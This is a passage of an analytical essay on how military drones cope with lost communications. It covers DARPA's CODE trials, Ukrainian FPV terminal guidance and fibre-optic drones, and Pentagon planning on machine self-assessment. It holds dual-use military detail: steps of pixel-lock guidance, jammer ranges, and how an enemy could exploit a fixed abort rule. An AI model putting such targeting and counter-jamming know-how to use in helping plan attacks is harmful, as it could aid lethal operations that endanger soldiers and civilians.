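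Suppose an operator has already picked a launcher, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a truck has since taken its place. When the same software identifies the vehicle as a launcher, it is right about 99.9 per cent of the time. Recognition software is therefore much safer for confirming a person's choice of target than for making the choice. To estimate its own error rate, the software would need to account for how many similar vehicles are nearby, and a cut-off munition may not have that information.

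Even a perfect estimate of recognition error wouldn't settle whether an attack is proportionate. Software might count six people near the launcher, and engineers could test such counts against photographs. But whether six deaths would be excessive depends on the military value of destroying the launcher at that moment. It may be about to fire on a city or have run out of missiles, or the two sides may have agreed a ceasefire since the link failed. No later measurement shows whether the harm was excessive, so engineers couldn't calibrate an estimate of whether it would be. Experienced lawyers can disagree about it even when they have all the facts.

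A munition's self-assessment can still help if it can only stop an attack, never authorise one. Before launch, the commander might decide that destroying a particular launcher doesn't justify any civilian harm. The munition would then abort if it detected anyone within 50 m of the launcher, or if its confidence that it had the right target fell below a set level. The commander still makes the legal judgement. The munition only checks facts, and it will sometimes get them wrong. If its detector misses people one time in ten, it will still attack in one in ten cases where someone is there.

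The rule also prevents some lawful attacks. A commander in contact with the munition might accept a small risk to a bystander to stop a launcher that was about to fire on a city, but a munition following the fixed rule would turn away. An enemy who worked out the rule could protect its launchers by parking a bus next to each one.

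## What trials and the war in Ukraine have shown

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme flew small teams of drones on test ranges until 2019, with communications and GPS switched off. The trials were controlled but small, and DARPA published few results. In Ukraine, two armies have since used millions of drones under real jamming, but most figures from the war come from people who fly, buy or sell the drones.

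### DARPA's trials

DARPA wanted its CODE programme to turn existing drones into teams. *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) describes one commander supervising six or more aircraft, instead of a full crew for each. The aircraft would share what they found, divide up the work and carry on when communications were weak or broken. The programme therefore aimed to save staff as much as to survive jamming.

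The first phase took place entirely in simulation. By its end, the two lead teams had chosen about 20 autonomous behaviours to develop, according to DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016). A prototype control screen let a commander circle some drones, name them as a group and tell them to search an area. The software then divided up the search and either started it or waited for approval, depending on rules set before the mission.

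In the second phase, teams led by Lockheed Martin and Raytheon flew RQ-23 Tigershark drones at China Lake in California. According to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018), these flights mainly showed that the software framework and test equipment worked. DARPA then chose Raytheon to finish the software.

The hardest tests came in the third phase, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of ground and flight tests with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and they then operated without communications or GPS for extended periods. They had to find and attack targets behind simulated air defences, including some that appeared only during the flight.

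In the final demonstration, in February 2019, six Tigersharks flew with up to 14 virtual aircraft. Over four runs, the team activated virtual targets, threats and countermeasures. The aircraft carried out their objectives even with communications offline and GPS unavailable, according to DARPA (2019). Before CODE, a drone that lost contact reverted to its last programmed mission. CODE aircraft could instead share information and respond together to a new threat. The US Navy's aviation command took over the software when DARPA's part ended that year.

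DARPA's accounts of the Yuma tests give the number of aircraft and the conditions, but no success rate, no count of missed or mistaken targets, and no comparison with the same aircraft following an ordinary lost-link rule. The verdict in the headline of C4ISRNET's *DARPA claims drone autonomy program an undeniable success* (2019) is DARPA's own. Four runs were too few to establish a success rate, because a system that succeeds only 47 per cent of the time would succeed four times in a row about one time in 20.

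The tests were also easier than war in two ways. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA had in mind. The engineers scaled down the simulated threats to match, but computing time doesn't scale with speed. If the software takes five seconds to replan, an aircraft flying ten times faster covers ten times as much ground in that time. And because the targets were virtual, the engineers probably learned little about how often the software would mistake a real truck for a missile launcher.

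DARPA had originally wanted CODE's aircraft to evaluate themselves continuously. Its accounts of the two Yuma tests don't mention any aircraft estimating its chance of success, or abandoning its mission because the estimate was too low. The programme manager, Scott Wierzbanowski, described the aircraft as "adapting for deficiencies", which may have included detecting when one of them had a fault. But the published record covers only whether a cut-off team could continue its mission, not whether it could recognise that it should stop.

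### How many drones fail in Ukraine

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, has sent researchers to the front throughout the war. Its 2023 report *Meatgrinder* put Ukrainian losses at about 10,000 drones a month and reported at least one major Russian electronic warfare system for every 10 km of front. These systems were mostly there to defeat drones. RUSI didn't claim that jamming caused all the losses, though many people have since quoted the two figures together as if it had. Drones also crash, run out of battery and get shot down.

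Loss figures have since become a poor measure of failure. The most common type of attack drone is now the first-person-view (FPV) drone, whose pilot wears goggles that show the picture from its front camera. Most FPV drones are single-use and carry an explosive charge of up to 1.5 kg, according to an account in War on the Rocks. These drones are lost even when they hit their targets. Ukraine expects to build seven million drones in 2026, or more than 580,000 a month, according to LSE IDEAS (2026), a foreign policy think tank at the London School of Economics. The army intends most of them to be used only once.

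Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of soldiers, officials and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Ukrainian operators told her that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time. Highly skilled operators typically reach 30 to 50 per cent.

Jamming is one of several reasons for these failures. RUSI's later paper, *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), reports that electronic warfare can keep radio-controlled FPV drones out of part of the battlefield altogether. It also reports that the drones don't work in bad weather, are fairly easy to shoot down and carry too little explosive for many targets. It gives no overall failure rate or breakdown by cause.

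Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, told CSIS that Ukraine's own jamming frequently interferes with its drones. Units that are about to assault a Russian position jam heavily to protect their troops, which makes their own FPV drones hard to use. Watling found that they rely on artillery at that point, because unguided shells don't need a radio link.

### How camera guidance finishes the attack

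An FPV drone is most likely to lose its link in the last seconds of flight, as it drops out of the pilot's line of sight and approaches the target's jammer. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 m, according to CSIS. At 25 m/s, a drone crosses the last 300 m in 12 seconds.

Terminal guidance lets the drone cover this stretch alone. A typical attack goes as follows.

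1. The pilot flies the drone to the area by hand, finds a target on the video and marks it, usually by flipping a switch that puts a box around it.
2. The software stores the part of the picture inside the box. In each new frame, it searches near the last position for the patch that matches best.
3. The distance between the box and the point the drone is heading for shows how far off course the drone is, and the software steers to reduce it.
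4. The target fills more of the picture as the drone approaches, so the software keeps enlarging the box and updating the stored patch.
5. If the link fails, the software carries on to impact. If it holds, the pilot may still be able to make small corrections.

Soldiers call the simplest version "pixel lock". It follows a patch of the image without recognising the object in it, so it can slip onto the background if a truck drives behind a tree or is the same colour as the field.

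Distance makes this much harder. If a camera has a 90-degree view and a picture 640 pixels wide, a 7 m truck seen from the side covers about 22 pixels from 100 m away, but only four or five from 500 m and two from 1 km. Systems that lock on from far away therefore need a higher-resolution camera or a narrower view. ZIR, a Ukrainian kit about the size of a bar of soap, has its own digital camera. Its makers told CSIS that it locks on from 1 km and hits moving targets to within about 90 cm.

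Another widely used system, the VGI-9, can also fly through jamming before the target is in sight. The pilot's screen shows the strength of the signal and how far it stands above the noise. When the link begins to fail, the pilot levels the drone and turns on "cruise control", which holds its height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming. The pilot then takes over again and looks for a target. This is the opposite of the usual rule that a drone returns home when it loses its link, and it is extremely simple, since autopilots could hold a course this way decades ago.

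The pilot makes all the judgements about competence in this procedure by reading the signal meter, deciding whether the drone can get through, and confirming the target. The software then has to be right only for a short time. A drone 1 km away flying at 25 m/s hits the target 40 seconds after the pilot's last decision. If civilian vehicles arrive near the target once every two hours on average, the chance of one arriving in those 40 seconds is about 0.6 per cent, compared with nearly 10 per cent for a munition that flies for 12 minutes without contact.

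### Who measured the improvement

The best-known figure for the benefit of this guidance comes from Bondar, who reports that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. She relies on several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on the numbers. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out what experienced people believe during a war, but they aren't a measured trial, and some of the companies sell the systems.

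The size of the improvement is also uncertain. CSIS describes it as three- to fourfold, which is right for a unit that starts with a 20 per cent success rate. For a unit that starts at 10 per cent it would be at least sevenfold, and for highly skilled pilots it would be less than threefold. CSIS adds that units now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this is not separate confirmation because it follows from the same success rates. A unit needs about eight drones for each hit at a 12 per cent success rate, and 1.3 at 75 per cent.

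The 70 to 80 per cent success rate may leave out drones that the Russians shoot down on the way, because the guidance takes over only once the pilot has found a target. If 50 of every 100 drones got as far as a visible target and the guidance hit with three-quarters of those, the success rate per drone launched would be about 38 per cent. That is still two to four times the ordinary rate, but about half the quoted one. The term "hit" is also fairly loose here, because operators expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" and not at the weakest point of a tank.

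The hit rates are evidence that onboard guidance works, but only part of the improvement comes from surviving lost links. Bondar lists four reasons FPV missions fail: pilot error, jamming, terrain that blocks the signal, and moving targets. Guidance helps with all four. Operators described signal delays of two to three seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 64 km/h moves 36 to 53 m. Onboard software avoids that delay even when there is no jamming.

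However, an experienced officer in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Watling that his pilots would never use pixel lock if they could keep the video feed because, except against certain targets, "it leads to a massive reduction in effectiveness". Most of the Ukrainian operators Watling spoke to thought pixel lock was worth having against air defence systems, enemy drones and jammer antennas, which have fairly regular outlines.

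The two accounts may both be right. Bondar's figures seem to compare guided drones with ordinary missions, including those in which a poorly trained pilot missed or the link failed. Watling's officer was comparing the software with a good pilot who still had video. Suppose a pilot hits 50 per cent of the time with video and never without it, the software hits 30 per cent of the time, and the link fails on 60 per cent of approaches. Steering by hand would succeed in 20 per cent of attacks, and using the software every time would succeed in 30 per cent. A pilot who marks the target early, steers by hand unless the link fails, and then lets the software take over would succeed in 38 per cent.

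Sources disagree on how much the pilot matters. LSE IDEAS cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. If good units received the guided drones first, some of the improvement was probably due to their pilots.

The equipment is cheap enough to be worth buying even if the high figures are wrong. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. If a drone costs $500 (an illustrative price) and succeeds 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300. Adding a $100 module lowers the cost per hit if the success rate rises above 18 per cent. At 75 per cent, each hit would cost $800.

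In 2024 Ukraine began to purchase 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, and calculated that this would increase killing power at least twelvefold. That figure looks too high, because if the total number of drones stayed the same and half of them became four times as likely to hit, the number of hits would rise by a factor of 2.5.

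AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Ukraine's defence ministry and its technology accelerator Brave1, as reported in Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. A tenfold rise alone doesn't show how common such strikes have become. The two bodies have also run large trials in which each drone had to fly 2 km, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 m away and hit it. Such trials are much better evidence than interviews because every drone attempts the same task and someone counts the hits. They would better reflect conditions at the front if the organisers also jammed the communications link and used decoys.

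### Spiderweb and flights far beyond the front

In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bombers at several Russian airbases with small drones that its agents had brought close to the bases in lorries. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that, according to Ukraine, some of the drones lost contact with their operators and flew on to their targets with the help of AI.

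Ukraine had good reasons to publicise this, and "some" could mean two drones or fifty. The claim is plausible because the task suited the technology unusually well. A parked bomber is large and stationary, with a regular outline, and planners can study pictures of it for months. Attacking it involves few of the difficulties of attacking a moving truck near a village. If the claim is true, Spiderweb shows that software can finish an attack on a target that people chose and prepared for, but it is weak evidence that a drone could handle something unexpected.

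The same pattern has since spread to drones with a much longer range than FPV drones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes one-way attack drones that have a range of 30 to 200 km, cost thousands of dollars each and home in on their targets semi-autonomously. Analysts counted 130 strikes by such drones on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 alone. One model, the American-developed Hornet, connects to its operator through a Starlink satellite terminal. According to El HuffPost, sharp turns and steep dives can make the antenna lose the satellites, and the drone then stays locked on to the target its operator has marked. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, said operators often lose the signal just before impact. He also stressed that all systems now in use keep a person meaningfully involved, particularly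 in choosing the target.

Drones that strike deep inside Russia have to navigate alone for longer. They must first cross a strip of jammers about 60 km wide along the border, according to CSIS. The crossing takes 24 minutes at 150 km/h, in which time an inertial unit with a bias of one thousandth of $g$ would drift nearly 8 km. The drones therefore compare what their sensors detect with stored satellite images and terrain data. Planners give them routes of more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences.

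Long-range attack drones are the most self-reliant vehicles in the war, but people still make most of the judgments. The Lyutyi reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that describes the mission minute by minute. He also said that the final approach is mainly manual, even though the target may be more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials wouldn't explain how the drone maintains contact with its operator during the approach.

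Cheaper flying bombs that nobody steers are launched without this preparation, and Watling reports that Ukrainian units consider them easy to intercept and generally unsuccessful. The units still find them useful because a large salvo reveals where the air defences are and uses up their missiles. A bomb that turned back when it accurately estimated that it was likely to fail would not serve this purpose.

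However, an error can do more harm on a long flight. An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, warned that if a drone flew 200 km on its own, an error could make it a threat to friendly troops or civilians. He expected operators to remain necessary for years. In his view, an operator could guide the drone to the right area, and it might then search for a target by itself. Letting a drone do this would be a much bigger step than pixel lock, because the software would choose what to attack.

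### Keeping the pilot connected

The alternative to autonomy is to keep the link from failing. The most successful method in Ukraine uses a very old technology, the cable. The drone unwinds a spool of optical fibre behind it as it flies, and commands and video travel along the fibre as light. Because the link doesn't use radio, jammers can't drown it out and hills don't block it, so the pilot keeps a clear picture until impact.

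Such drones make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, but this is a large shift towards keeping a human in control, and it happened when guidance modules were cheap and widely available.

The drawback of fibre is its weight. Ordinary coated fibre is a quarter of a millimetre thick and weighs roughly 70 g per kilometre, so a 10 km spool holds about 0.7 kg of fibre and a 20 km spool about 1.4 kg, nearly as much as the explosive charge of a common FPV drone. The drone must therefore be larger or carry less explosive. The fibre can also snag or break, and it is used up on every flight. Its range is sufficient for most attacks near the front. Watling reports that the majority of FPV kills occur within 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward positions, so a pilot 10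 km behind them needs about 13 km of fibre. Drones of this size cannot carry enough fibre to reach targets as distant as refineries.

Fibre also doesn't protect the pilot. According to Watling, Russian forces systematically hunt Ukrainian drone crews and can find and strike those who use fibre too. As pilots move back to safety, their drones can't reach as far.

Radio links have improved as well. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its older X2 drone used fixed frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when planners had Iraq and Afghanistan in mind. Russian jamming cut the drone's range and broke its links, and Skydio's reputation in Ukraine suffered. The company visited Ukraine more than 30 times while developing a successor that resists jamming and navigates without GPS, and it has shipped about 1,000 drones there.

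The V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, is perhaps the best example of a drone whose radio link held. In Ukraine, frequency hopping and stronger transmitters first protected it. It later flew in a test against seven powerful jammers operating at once. Ukrainian forces then launched it from about 40 km behind the front and flew it 95 km into contested territory. It found a Russian air defence battery and sent back the coordinates, and Ukrainian rockets hit the target. Shield AI attributes the success largely to software that works out the drone's position without GPS. But the drone also had to report the battery's position, so the mission depended on communications as much as on autonomy. The account comes from the manufacturer, and a single strike can't show how often the link would hold.

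| Way to keep the link | Reach in Ukraine | Main cost | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical fibre | As long as the spool, so roughly 10 to 20 km on a small drone | Weight, and a new spool for every flight | The fibre can break, and the enemy can still find the pilot |
| Frequency hopping | 95 km past the front for the V-BAT | A more complex radio | A strong jammer can cover many channels at once |
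| Relay drone | Beyond hills and the horizon | A second aircraft and its crew | CSIS reports that relays aren't always available or reliable |
| Satellite terminal | Up to 200 km for drones of the Hornet's type | A terminal that is destroyed with the drone | The antenna can lose the satellites in a steep dive |

Engineers can combine these methods with terminal guidance, as the makers of the Hornet did. A good link shortens the part of the flight that the software must handle alone, and a brief loss of the link does much less harm when the software can take over.

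### What the war has created demand for

Ukrainian forces have bought software that handles single tasks, such as holding a course through jamming, finding a position from images of the ground, or following a target a person has marked. CSIS concludes that autonomy as the American military defines it, the ability to pursue a goal independently in complex and unpredictable conditions, is not yet present on the battlefield. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely.

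None of these functions requires a drone to estimate its own competence, and buyers of single-use drones have little reason to pay for such an estimate. A drone that turns back after losing its link probably won't be recovered, and its crew may not want it to return with a live charge. The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that cut-off machines need some autonomy, but fairly weak evidence that they need to estimate their own competence.

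The low demand for self-assessment doesn't show that there is little need for it. Buyers respond to their own gains and losses, and if a badly guided drone kills a farmer, the army that launched it doesn't bear most of the harm. In addition, the targets near the front are mostly soldiers and military vehicles in areas that many civilians have left. The same software would make more serious mistakes over a busy city.

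Buyers also don't have a good enough product to choose. CSIS warns that current AI models are opaque and unpredictable in combat, and that full autonomy will remain high-risk unless operators can understand how the software makes decisions. A reliable measure of the software's confidence would help, but an inexpensive chip may not have the computing power for it yet. Conditions at the front also change so quickly that engineers constantly have to retrain the recognition software, and any estimate of its reliability would go out of date just as fast.

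Demand for autonomy could change as drones become reusable. The Fourth Law is developing a drone that drops a bomb by itself and then returns, and eventually wants it to fly the whole mission without a pilot or a radio signal. Suppose a hit is worth 10, a failed attack loses a drone worth 5, and a safe return loses nothing. The drone should then attack only if its chance of success is above one in three. Until now the pilot has made that judgement from the video, but a drone that flies the whole mission in radio silence would have to make it without one.

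## How the argument entered the Pentagon's autonomy plans

Pentagon planners wanted drones that could work without a constant link to an operator long before Ukraine began to buy guidance modules. They hoped to save staff and satellite bandwidth, make decisions faster, and withstand jamming, though jamming was at first a minor reason. Their planning documents also include the idea that a machine should recognize its own limits, mostly in discussions of whether people can trust autonomous systems.

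### Saving staff and bandwidth

Every few years the Pentagon has published a 25-year plan for its unmanned vehicles. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* (2011), which followed editions from 2007 and 2009, lists seven challenges, including autonomy and communications. Under autonomy, the planners wanted to reduce "the manpower burden and reliance on full-time high-speed communications links" and speed up decisions.

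The Air Force had the most obvious staffing problem. It was working towards 65 round-the-clock drone patrols and needed 1,750 pilots for them, or about 27 per patrol. Budgets left little room to hire more. General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said the trend couldn't continue indefinitely and wanted automation to reduce the number of people needed to fly the drones and process their data. General James Cartwright, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a waste of manpower to have analysts stare at "Death TV" for hours to find a single target.

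But analysts also catch some of the software's mistakes. If the Pentagon cuts analysts to save money, nobody makes that check even when the link works perfectly, so the effect can be much the same as jamming.

Saving bandwidth also shifts work to the drone's software. The planners doubted that satellite capacity would keep up with demand, so they wanted drones to process data on board and send only the critical parts. According to the Department of Defense, full-motion video takes roughly ten times as much bandwidth as the data that controls the aircraft. Dropping the video would free about 91 per cent of the capacity the two use together, but the crew would then see only what the software had selected.

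Suppose a drone takes 1,000 pictures and can send 50. If it sends the 50 its software rates most likely to show a launcher, analysts never see the launchers the software missed. It might be better to include some uncertain pictures, so that people can decide the difficult cases. To select them, the software must estimate fairly accurately how likely each picture is to show a launcher, whether or not an enemy is jamming signals.

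In the roadmap's chapter on autonomy, the planners first describe the savings in staff and money and the gains in speed. They then note that autonomy would allow vehicles to operate where outside control is impossible or very limited, such as in caves, water and areas with enemy jamming or degraded communications.

### Software that may "fail badly"

The same chapter explains why a cut-off machine might need a check on its own behaviour. Software that is extremely good at solving specific problems "may fail, and fail badly" in situations its programmers didn't prepare it for. The planners thought that artificial systems lacked a person's ability to step back from a problem and ask what the commander would want in the new circumstances.

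Most of their remedies were steps for people to take before the vehicle went into service. They wanted realistic testing, including tests by "red teams" that look for weaknesses as an enemy would, and safeguards to limit the harm from failures. They accepted that no testing could guarantee error-free operation of a complex system. If a vehicle met a situation nobody had anticipated, policy guidelines were to ensure that it kept operating appropriately. The chapter does not explain how the vehicle would recognise such a situation.

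One part of the chapter comes close to self-assessment. The Department of Defense wanted vehicles to combine data from several sensors and change how much they relied on each. A camera is usually better than radar for identifying an object, and radar is better for measuring its distance. But a camera pointed at the sun produces useless data, and changing clouds alter the shadows it records. The planners wanted vehicles to notice such problems and adjust, but said that nobody could yet build this. They presented it as a way to improve perception and didn't connect it with lost communications links.

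They also worried about losing human attention, and gave the example of volcanic ash, a danger nobody can reliably predict when an eruption begins. A crew that hears about the ash can reroute a drone, but a drone without a link would have to detect the ash itself or keep flying until the ash damaged its engine.

The roadmap divided autonomy into four levels. At the highest, the vehicle would turn human goals into tasks and carry them out alone. A person could still intervene in an emergency, though perhaps only after a significant delay. If jamming cuts the vehicle's communications, that delay may last for the rest of the flight.

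### The Defense Science Board's first study

In its 2012 report, the Defense Science Board warned that most experience with drones came from places without a capable enemy. But the Pentagon had mainly asked the board how to use autonomy more aggressively, and the board concluded that the services were using too little. Its strongest practical argument was again about staff. New capabilities had brought extra operators and training at a cost the board considered unsustainable. With budgets about to shrink, it thought manpower savings might be an important benefit of autonomy.

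The board hoped that one person could operate several vehicles, at least for large parts of a mission. This would be much easier if each vehicle could recognise when it needed help. For example, an operator supervising six drones that each need five minutes of attention an hour would be busy only half the time. But if a jammer cuts off all six, their requests for help go unanswered. If the Pentagon wants self-assessment only to save staff, it may not pay for a fallback for lost communications.

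Much of the technology that unmanned vehicles needed to operate alone already existed. The Defense Science Board found that laboratories had proved software for detecting faults, managing a vehicle's health and communications, and planning for contingencies, but that the services made little use of it. Such software could detect that a drone's engine was failing and suggest another place to land. It couldn't assess whether the drone's image software would recognise a launcher in fog. The board judged that some other functions were still too immature for operators to delegate confidently to a computer.

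It recommended more research on perception, the testing of autonomous systems, large teams of crewed and unmanned vehicles, and how people and machines work together. A drone that had lost communications would benefit from better perception and testing, but much less from research on interfaces, because no operator would be in contact with it.

The board also described two design trade-offs that become more serious when contact is lost. Tuning software for the best results in familiar situations makes it more likely to fail in unfamiliar ones, and software that plans quickly can get stuck with a bad plan. A drone might, for example, choose the fastest route for photographing a set of roads and then meet a headwind that makes the route impossible to finish. An operator watching the fuel figures would change the plan, but a drone that has lost contact has to detect the problem itself.

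The autonomous functions then in use had bypassed formal testing because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan made them urgent. This was a problem for self-assessment as well as safety, since a vehicle can't check whether it is within its operating limits if nobody has measured them.

Finally, the board asserted that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, partly to calm fears about computers taking uncontrolled action. This reasonably describes a connected drone, but when a drone loses its link, the only supervision left is the limits people put into its software beforehand.

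### The turn to the Pacific

The next roadmap, the US Department of Defense's edition for 2013 to 2038, adds a stronger enemy to the reasoning. It lists three pressures on the department's plans for unmanned vehicles: combat had shown that the vehicles were useful, budgets were falling, and the United States was shifting its attention to the Asia-Pacific, where the vehicles might have to work inside anti-access and area-denial zones.

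Pentagon planners wanted unmanned vehicles that could survive against a much more capable enemy, but they expected to have less money for them. The Pentagon had requested $5.6 billion for unmanned systems in the 2013 fiscal year. A year later, its request for developing and buying unmanned aircraft was a third lower.

The Pentagon first planned to counter the threat by protecting the communications link. The roadmap states that to survive in contested areas, future vehicles must have better and more resilient communications, stronger protection against tampering, and suitable designs. Near-term goals included smaller anti-jam systems and navigation that doesn't depend on GPS. If these measures work, the crew can stay in contact and keep catching errors, which weakens the case for self-assessment.

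The chapter on autonomy goes further, calling for vehicles that people could leave "untethered". It predicts that such technology will decide future wars and links it directly to the Navy's and Air Force's efforts to get past an enemy's defences. Navy and Pentagon leaders had made autonomy a high priority, but the US Department of Defense concedes that nobody had identified specific ways to introduce technologies that would increase it. A committee of naval research advisers was still studying where autonomy would be most useful.

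The roadmap also distinguishes between executing a mission and performing it. Suppose a drone sent to photograph a bridge finds it under cloud. If the drone only executes its plan, it flies the route and returns with pictures of cloud. To perform the mission, it might wait for a gap or descend below the cloud, which requires it to monitor whether its actions are working, a simple form of self-assessment. But the planners were interested in machines that find another way to reach a goal. They said much less about how a machine would recognise that a goal was out of reach and that it should go home.

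An Army-led research alliance came closer to this problem. For an experiment planned for fiscal year 2014, it imagined a unit of four or five soldiers approaching a building where a fugitive is hiding. The commander can't spare a soldier, so he tells a robot to cover the back door. The robot has to understand the order, find a suitable position, watch the door, report anything important, and then rejoin the unit.

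The alliance listed as an obstacle that the robots of the time were opaque and couldn't explain what they were doing, "primarily because they don't know". It wanted robots that could explain their own behaviour and seek guidance when they needed it. That requires some self-knowledge, but these robots would use it to communicate with soldiers on the other side of the building, whereas a drone hundreds of kilometres from its crew needs it to make its own decisions.

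Cost was an argument against greater autonomy. According to the US Department of Defense, more autonomous vehicles would need extra sensors to understand their surroundings. But George Solhan of the Office of Naval Research warned that the military couldn't support small teams of Marines with robots whose sensors cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A second camera or an independent navigation sensor would help a vehicle detect its own mistakes, but it is easy to remove when the price has to come down.

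The roadmap still listed rules of engagement for lost links among its unsolved problems. It called for vehicles to report changes in their targets and status to operators, who could then override them, but this also works only while the operators can receive the reports.

### The "envelope of competence"

In November 2014 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board for a second study of autonomy. By the time the study appeared in June 2016, the US military had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 per cent of all its aircraft. People controlled the vast majority of its robots and unmanned vehicles remotely.

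The Defense Science Board listed six conditions in which autonomy is especially useful: intermittent communications, a need for fast decisions, a large amount or variety of data, complicated coordination, danger, and long missions. A drone with a perfect link might still benefit from more autonomy in the last five.

The study comes closest to the full argument when it compares military and commercial machines. A company can often simplify its machines' surroundings, and it can automate the easy parts of a job and leave the hard parts to people. It also seldom faces an opponent who is trying to make its machines fail. The board wrote that using people to make up for the limits of autonomous systems might be difficult or even impossible in contested environments. A military machine may therefore lose its human check where an enemy is making mistakes more likely.

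The board used this comparison to explain why the Pentagon couldn't rely on industry for everything it needed. The next chapter, on trust, lists "lack of self- or environmental awareness" among the obstacles to trusting a machine. As the board uses the term, self-awareness can be as simple as knowing the battery level or as difficult as recognising that the machine is working outside its original design assumptions. Environmental awareness includes noticing ice on a wing, jammed communications and the subtler effects of GPS spoofing. The board adds that the machine must also be able to adapt to what it notices.

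That passage describes most of what a cut-off drone needs, including checks on its own condition and surroundings, and a suitable response. But the board treats jamming there as one more thing for a machine to detect, and doesn't argue that jamming makes all the other checks more important by cutting the drone off from its crew.

In discussing testing, the board also notes that people continuously monitor most systems and can correct them when they go wrong. An autonomous system may have periods with little or no communication, when it must behave reliably and in known ways. The board therefore proposes more thorough testing beforehand. Engineers would run thousands of simulated cases, then use real trials to check that the simulation was right about the extreme ones.

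Better testing and self-assessment depend on each other. If tests show that a drone's image software works until visibility falls below 500 m, a commander who knows the weather over the target can use that result. But if fog might form after the drone loses contact, the drone also has to measure visibility itself and have a planned response for when visibility drops below 500 m.

### Who receives the warning

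By 2016, Pentagon documents were proposing several kinds of self-monitoring, for different purposes.

| What the vehicle would monitor | Main purpose | Who would act on it | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of its engine | Cheaper, better-timed maintenance | Maintenance crew | US Department of Defense |
| Signs of spoofing or intrusion | Protection against cyberattack | Operator, after an alert | Defense Science Board |
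| Whether it is leaving its envelope | Adapting, and keeping its teammates' trust | The vehicle, and human or machine teammates | Defense Science Board |
| Whether a command would break its operating rules | Preventing damage and blocking malicious commands | The vehicle | Defense Science Board |

Only the last two could directly help a drone that has lost contact. The check on commands resembles runtime assurance and needs no communications link. The robot would run each command through an onboard simulator before carrying it out, and would refuse any command that broke one of the robot's operating rules in the simulation. If the simulation showed that an enemy was about to capture the robot, the robot could erase its key data.

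The check on whether a vehicle is leaving its envelope was the most ambitious. The Defense Science Board wanted a vehicle to use information about its health, surroundings and design limits in its own reasoning and to share it with its teammates, who could then respond when the vehicle left its envelope or was about to. Because a teammate could be another machine, this might still work in a group of drones that has lost contact with its headquarters but can communicate over short distances. For example, a drone with a failing camera could hand its part of a search to one with a working camera.

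The board's formal recommendations left out much of this. The board asked the Pentagon's acquisition chief to require programmes to plan and budget for self-monitoring from the earliest stages of development, but it didn't specify what a system should monitor or how accurately. It was more specific in a separate recommendation on cybersecurity, which said that systems should monitor themselves for spoofing, unauthorised access and intrusion in a way "that alerts the operator". A drone that has lost its link can't alert anyone, so on its own this measure would fail in one of the situations where spoofing is most dangerous.

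The board also wanted machines to explain their actions. It noted that people often can't diagnose a problem quickly enough when automation suddenly hands control back to them. Explanations might help, and the board thought they were especially important where human control isn't an option. But if that's because the link is down, the machine can't send an explanation either, so the explanation can only help investigators afterwards, if the vehicle comes back.

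Another of the board's ideas is better suited to a vehicle that has lost contact, because it would let people make some of the judgements before launch. The board suggested giving people a record of a machine's training and experience, much as a soldier's rank and service history show what that soldier can do. After reading the record, a commander could decide not to send a drone on a mission where it was likely to lose contact in conditions it had never encountered.

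The study also noted that an enemy might exploit a vehicle's fail-safe and return-to-base modes. It advised designers to remove unnecessary vulnerabilities at the start, but a vehicle that can't contact its operators still needs some kind of fallback.

### Resilience and trust

Later in the decade, Pentagon planners wrote about communications-denied operation mainly as a cybersecurity problem. They reasoned that a vehicle without a network can't depend on defenders elsewhere, so it should be able to recover from a cyberattack by itself and keep as much performance as possible while it does. They also noted that much AI software ran on remote computers, which a cut-off vehicle can't reach.

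The Pentagon's plans discussed trust separately from the loss of communications. They required autonomous systems to explain their decisions, goals and plans to operators while running, so that people would stay in charge of approving missions. A vehicle could meet this requirement on a test range and still be unable to send its explanations to operators after losing contact with them.

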